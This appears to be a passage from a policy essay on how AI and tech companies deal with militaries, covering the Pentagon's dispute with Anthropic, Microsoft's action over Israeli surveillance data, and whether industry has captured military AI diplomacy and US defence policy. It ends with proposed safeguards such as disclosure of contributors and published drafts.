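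OpenAI keeps control of safety software that it can update while the military is using its models, which gives it more technical means to interfere than Anthropic had. This makes the Pentagon's fear of sabotage by Anthropic harder to understand. In court, the government eventually relied on the risk that Anthropic would tamper with a future version of Claude. The Pentagon tests each new version before approving it, but it may doubt that testing would expose deliberate tampering.

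Courts have disagreed about the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, but left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to block uses the Pentagon considered authorised, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

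That ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of defence work. Officials had already planned to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In a brief supporting the company, seventeen former officials warned that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The request was apparently still pending in early December 2026.

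### Microsoft

In May 2025 Microsoft announced that a review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It also acknowledged that it can't see what customers do on their own servers. In August The Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud.

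Microsoft opened a second review, and on 25 September Brad Smith announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country. Its investigators found support for parts of the reporting in Microsoft's own business records, including records of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands, and did not read the customer's data.

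Microsoft enforced its existing rule without changing the text, which makes this case the best evidence that a usage policy can bind a military customer. But it acted only after journalists exposed the project, following months of protest by its own employees. The decision covered particular services, and the company continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere soon after the August story, so the surveillance may have continued without Microsoft.

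### Interest, authority and bargaining power

The sceptical view is that company rules follow commercial interest. Google and OpenAI fit this view best, since both relaxed their rules as the military market grew and later accepted a version of the Pentagon's clause. Google's 2018 pledge fits too, because a company that depends on scarce engineers has a business reason to listen when they resign. But the timing doesn't prove the motive, and Hassabis and Manyika may believe what they wrote.

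Anthropic's conduct is harder to explain by commercial interest. The company told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Michael accused it of using the negotiations for publicity, and government lawyers pointed out that its valuation had since risen, so a reputation for principle may have helped it commercially. But if accepting the clause and refusing it both count as evidence of commercial interest, the theory explains very little. Microsoft's decision is ambiguous because the company gave up some business but also calmed a public controversy.

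Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should determine what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president, and Anthropic agrees that the military should make military decisions. But a supplier that refuses to sell its product for one purpose doesn't control the army, as long as the army can buy from someone else. The Pentagon had an agreement with OpenAI within hours. Hegseth's argument is stronger where a supplier is hard to replace, and the Pentagon did need months to move its classified work off Claude.

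The argument that elected governments should decide how militaries use AI is weaker when the people affected can't vote for those governments. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank can't vote in Israeli elections, but Israel's military recorded their calls. The argument also depends on governments having set limits for companies to defer to. An "any lawful purpose" clause is only as strict as the law, and REAIM outcome documents don't add to that law because they are non-binding. A binding treaty would restrict what is lawful for the states that joined it, and so what they could do under such contracts. Companies that accept these clauses because they think governments should decide therefore have a reason to want binding rules.

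The customer's bargaining power accounts for the sharpest contrast among the four companies. Microsoft enforced its rule against one unit of a foreign military and kept the rest of the relationship. Anthropic tried to keep two limits in its dealings with the Pentagon, and the government tried to cut it off from every military contractor. Bargaining power also helps explain why OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons defers to the Pentagon's own policy. Still, two cases aren't enough to separate the effect of bargaining power from that of technical control. Microsoft could switch off services it ran itself, whereas Anthropic had handed over a model it could neither observe nor withdraw. OpenAI has kept the technical control that Anthropic lacked, but the public record doesn't show that OpenAI has ever used that control to stop the Pentagon from doing something.

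## The charge of regulatory capture and the replies to it

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition from social science in which regulatory capture requires a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. By this definition, a company that lobbies for weak rules and gets them has not necessarily captured its regulator.

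Lobbying is an attempt to influence policy. There is no capture if it fails, if it succeeds and the public benefits, or if governments adopt a bad policy for their own reasons. Expert advice influences policy too, but Wei and colleagues consider some of it inevitable and desirable, because regulators need technical knowledge that companies have. In practice, a witness can advise and lobby in the same answer. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing with a cryptocurrency exchange that had hired former senior officials with experience fighting cybercrime. The staffer found the officials' information helpful, but they mixed it with points that suited the company.

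In the classic 1971 model of capture, established firms seek strict rules, such as licensing, to keep out competitors. Critics of military AI mostly fear that companies will instead keep the rules weak or prevent them.

The definition is hard to apply to military AI diplomacy, which has no regulator and has produced no binding rule. People also disagree about what the public interest is. Wei's interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, although preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. States negotiating over weapons have even less in common, since a limit that protects one country's civilians may take an advantage away from another country's army.

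### Two studies of AI policy in general

Wei and colleagues interviewed congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts in early 2024 about American policy on general-purpose AI. They did not approach employees of companies that develop such AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

| Channel of influence | How it works | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
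| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding and partnerships | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
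| Media capture | Shaping press coverage | 7 |

Only four interviewees considered donations and gifts important. The counts reflect what experts worry about, which may differ from what companies do most often or most successfully. Almost three years ago, most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy, though many were concerned about its influence.

In the interviews, an AI ethics researcher said that attention to text and image generation lets other uses of AI, including military ones, go ignored. The former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know more than their opponents. That advantage matters most in writing practical guidance, and at A Coruña states sought industry's help with that task.

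In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) compiled a list of 27 mechanisms that enable capture, in five categories, and searched for them in 100 news articles. They used 25 articles to test the list and 75 from Reuters to see which mechanisms were most common. The articles covered the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the general AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, which are separate from the REAIM series. The researchers found 249 instances of the mechanisms. Most involved either shaping the public debate or evading and contentiously interpreting laws on matters such as privacy and copyright. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires a lighter touch.

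Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, so the total of 249 is not a count of captured policies. Their mechanisms include lobbying, which counts as capture under Wei's definition only if it leads to a harmful policy. Neither study examined military diplomacy, but both suggest looking for capture in how the debate is framed more than in payments.

### Influence on American defence policy

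The best evidence about military suppliers comes from Washington. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice report, compiles the spending of new and traditional contractors. The last column of the table shows each company's lobbying spending as a share of its defence revenue.

| Company | Lobbying, 2025 | Compared with 2020 | Defence revenue, fiscal 2025 | Lobbying per $1,000 of revenue |
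| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Palantir | $4.4 million | about double | $903 million | $4.87 |
| Anduril | $1.7 million | about triple | $912 million | $1.86 |
| Lockheed Martin | $11.7 million | slightly lower | $76 billion | $0.15 |
| RTX | $10.6 million | slightly lower | $35 billion | $0.30 |

The traditional contractors still spend more on lobbying in total, but Palantir spends about 30 times as much as Lockheed Martin relative to its defence revenue. Part of that difference may be because Palantir presumably lobbies for its civilian business too.

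People from the industry have also moved into the Army. Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, became under secretary in September 2025, responsible for the Army's business operations and acquisition strategy. He said he would give up his remaining Anduril stock and recuse himself from most matters affecting the company's finances. A few months earlier, the Army Reserve had commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels to advise on AI. They included Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, and an executive from OpenAI. The Army says the four will have no part in its contracts with companies, but Toh and Ayoub point out that general advice to use more AI could still benefit the executives' employers.

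Toh and Ayoub think industry leaders have gained influence over how the Pentagon buys, tests and oversees their own products. Sankar has blamed regulation and bureaucracy for the West's loss of deterrence against China. The Pentagon has since begun to overhaul its purchasing rules and has sharply cut its work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk to civilians. Congress has also relaxed a law that requires contractors to certify their costs when there is little competition. In 2025 it raised the threshold to $10 million per contract, and companies that don't usually sell to the military are now exempt. Supporters of these changes say the old paperwork caused delays and deterred new suppliers.

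This comes closer to capture than anything documented at REAIM or the UN. Less weapons testing is plausibly bad for the public, and the companies that benefit from faster purchasing argued for it. But the claim that their arguments led to the cuts is still an inference. Hegseth wants the military to buy weapons faster, and he might have made the same cuts without encouragement from Palantir.

Companies that influence policy at home could also affect diplomacy indirectly, because delegates take instructions from their governments. A supplier with good access to a defence ministry may not need to attend an international meeting to influence it. But Toh and Ayoub's evidence concerns domestic policy and doesn't show that a company shaped the American position on any REAIM text.

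### Critics of the talks themselves

Some peace groups object to the talks regardless of who attends. In a joint submission to UNODA, Peace Movement Aotearoa and Stop Killer Robots Aotearoa New Zealand called responsible military AI "surely an oxymoron". They wrote that states already developing AI targeting were promoting the idea "as a way of undermining the push towards a binding instrument". They noted that some of these states are home to technology companies that supply Israel's military, but they directed this accusation at the governments, not the companies.

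In principle, the UN talks on military AI don't compete with the treaty talks, which continue separately. But a second set of meetings may take up small delegations' time and let governments look active without accepting a ban. The international Stop Killer Robots campaign, at least, considers the wider subject worth negotiating. In its own submission, it said the principles agreed so far were "too weak and vague to prevent civilian harm", and asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons as well as strong rules on other military AI.

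The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) puts more blame on the companies. The section on war profiteering in its 2025 submission to the UN traces Anduril's path from border surveillance to attack drones, and cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company won about $28 billion from military budgets between 2018 and 2022. WILPF thinks governance can't withstand the profits and power that developers seek. It wants a global ban on military uses of AI, and a pledge from companies and engineers never to work on them.

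The contracts show that companies have a strong motive to influence the rules, but not that they have succeeded. WILPF rejects the activity that the talks are meant to regulate, so its position also leaves little to discuss about the terms on which companies should take part.

Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* describes something closer to agenda-setting. At the opening panel in A Coruña, speakers contrasted fast AI development with slow military purchasing and recommended shortening the purchasing process. Participants at several sessions talked about "AI solutions" without saying what problem they would solve. The article blames marketing for a "fabricated fear of falling behind" and argues that purchasing takes time partly because armies have to check that equipment is safe and works.

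If this was an attempt to set the agenda, it had little effect on the outcome document, in which states called for robust testing and for making it part of procurement. Just Security praised the text as pragmatic. The article also attributes the call for faster purchasing to the panel, without identifying a company behind it.

### UNIDIR's framework for industry

Companies are more directly involved in UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*, which the institute launched at A Coruña with the UN human rights office. The framework will consist of voluntary principles and practical guidelines for companies. It is also meant to show governments how to purchase responsibly.

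UNIDIR names Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation as contributors. Others chose not to be listed publicly. Contributors don't have to endorse the result or make any commitments. According to UNIDIR (2026), the organisers held a closed-door meeting before the launch with companies attending the summit. They discussed how the technology could be misused, where testing falls short and what governance should cover first. The meeting followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

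The framework will also build on the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE), which Microsoft helped UNIDIR set up. In its submission to UNODA, Microsoft said it was an active participant in RAISE and recommended that others support it. None of this shows that Microsoft paid for RAISE or the framework, or controlled what either produced.

UNIDIR has good reasons to work this way besides the influence of design choices on how systems behave. Engineers may be more willing to discuss failures when competitors and journalists can't quote them. UNIDIR also plans to involve governments, academics and civil society, so companies won't be the only authors.

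A supplier that contributes to a voluntary framework may help write the standard that governments later use to judge its products. Because some contributors aren't named, outsiders can't tell which suppliers are in that position. A voluntary framework could also weaken the case for a binding one if governments treat it as enough.

It is too early to call the framework captured, because UNIDIR launched it as a programme of work, not a finished text. One test will be how it compares with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which every company should already look for harm linked to its products and help remedy the harm it causes. If the framework sets a lower standard for companies that supply armies, critics will have a specific outcome to object to, but they would still need to show that industry was responsible for it.

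### Company requests and the 2026 text

Companies have also put requests in writing, so readers can compare them with what states adopted at A Coruña. Microsoft sent its recommendations to the UN in 2025. Palantir made its proposals to a House of Lords committee in 2023, so they were aimed at British policy, not REAIM.

| Request | Company | Pathways to Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flexible rules that are not "overly prescriptive" | Microsoft | Non-binding measures, many to be taken "where appropriate" |
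| Voluntary industry codes as part of international frameworks | Microsoft | Joint guidance with industry, but no mention of codes |
| Monitoring or compliance mechanisms where appropriate | Microsoft | None for the text itself |
| Clear statements of the conditions in which a system works | Palantir | Testing of systems for defined uses |
| Long-term product liability for developers | Palantir | Responsibility for states and individuals, with no mention of company liability |
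| Weapons reviews that address AI's brittleness | Palantir | Legal reviews under existing obligations |

Palantir proposed stricter rules than might be expected from a supplier. It wanted regulation to make developers responsible for how their products perform over the long term and to discourage exaggerated claims about AI. It also suggested that the reviews required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions before a state adopts a new weapon should assess brittleness, or failure in unfamiliar conditions. Such rules could favour Palantir over less experienced competitors, as in the classic model of capture, but they could also protect soldiers and civilians.

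States came closest to giving Microsoft the flexibility it wanted, and they left out product liability. In the REAIM text, they assign legal and ethical responsibility to "States and individuals (rather than machines and algorithms)". An individual could be an engineer, but states don't mention the engineer's employer. That omission suits suppliers, even though Palantir had asked for product liability rules elsewhere.

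The match with Microsoft's request proves little, because governments wanted flexibility too. States called for a "flexible, balanced, realistic and incremental" approach in the replies UNODA collected for the same UN report. Armies that plan to use AI have their own reasons to avoid strict rules. Microsoft may also have borrowed from governments, since its submission cites the REAIM summits, NATO's principles and the Pentagon's strategy on responsible AI.

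Another likely source for some of the wording is *Responsible by Design* (2025), the guidance report of the expert commission GC REAIM. States took note of the report's emphasis on "responsibility by design" in the Pathways, and Just Security found that the Pathways text echoes many of the report's recommendations.

Stronger evidence of influence would be a draft that changed after a company commented on it, especially if no government had asked for the change. A mismatch between a company's position and the draft doesn't rule out influence, because the most effective agenda-setting keeps an idea out of the draft, which would leave nothing to compare.

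### Replies to the charge

Defenders of industry participation can point out that only states endorse REAIM texts and vote at the UN. This limits what a company can do openly, but it doesn't answer the charge, because capture works by influencing the officials who decide.

The American and Chinese refusals to endorse the 2026 text are better evidence against the charge of capture. If American companies shaped the Pathways to suit themselves, they apparently failed to win their own government's support. Just Security suspects that the more specific measures helped deter the states that didn't endorse the text, which suggests that it had some force. A critic could answer that a supplier hoping for no rules would be happy with a text that the two leading military AI powers ignore. However, that would be capture only if suppliers had helped cause the refusals, and the public evidence doesn't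 show that they did.

The simplest alternative explanation is that weak rules serve governments' own interests. Russia rejects binding measures, the United States opposes a UN process, and many other states are buying the technology. These governments would probably have produced cautious, non-binding texts even if no company had taken part. Companies may still have weakened those texts, but critics have yet to identify a passage where this happened.

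UNIDIR argues that guidelines will be of little use if the companies expected to follow them don't help develop them. This argument, like the one from design choices, justifies asking companies what would work, but not keeping their names secret or letting them decide how strict the rules should be.

### Safeguards

Disclosure would be the easiest improvement. UNIDIR could require every contributor to the framework to be named, and could publish how much each funder gives and for which project. Readers could then check for conflicts of interest, which they can't do with an incomplete list. Some companies might withdraw, but governments could reasonably ask why a supplier wants to help write public guidance anonymously.

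To show who changed what, organisers would have to publish successive drafts and the written comments on them, not just names. Meetings could stay closed, since the Chatham House rule allows organisers to summarise the arguments without naming the speakers. Such a record could also clear companies of unfounded suspicion.

Governments also need other sources of expertise. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical knowledge in government and civil society, funding research independently of industry, and giving civil society more access to policymakers. Independent experts could check a company's claim that a rule is unworkable. Travel money and seats in drafting groups would help campaigners and poorer states raise subjects that suppliers prefer to avoid. These measures cost more than disclosure, and governments would have to keep paying for them.

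Officials who come from industry can recuse themselves from decisions about a former employer, as Obadal promised to do, but they can still shape general policies that benefit the whole sector. A waiting period before they take charge of purchasing or negotiate norms would reduce that risk, but it would also mean losing some recent expertise.

The strictest option is to keep companies out of drafting and consult them only in public hearings. Birhane and colleagues draw on campaigns against the tobacco, pharmaceutical and oil industries that called for separating public and private interests and for binding rules on contacts between government and industry. Separation is harder in defence because, unlike a health ministry dealing with tobacco companies, a defence ministry buys the products it is negotiating about and talks to their makers all the time. Excluding companies from drafting would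 therefore leave their contacts with governments at home largely unaffected, unless states also disclosed what suppliers had told them about the negotiations.
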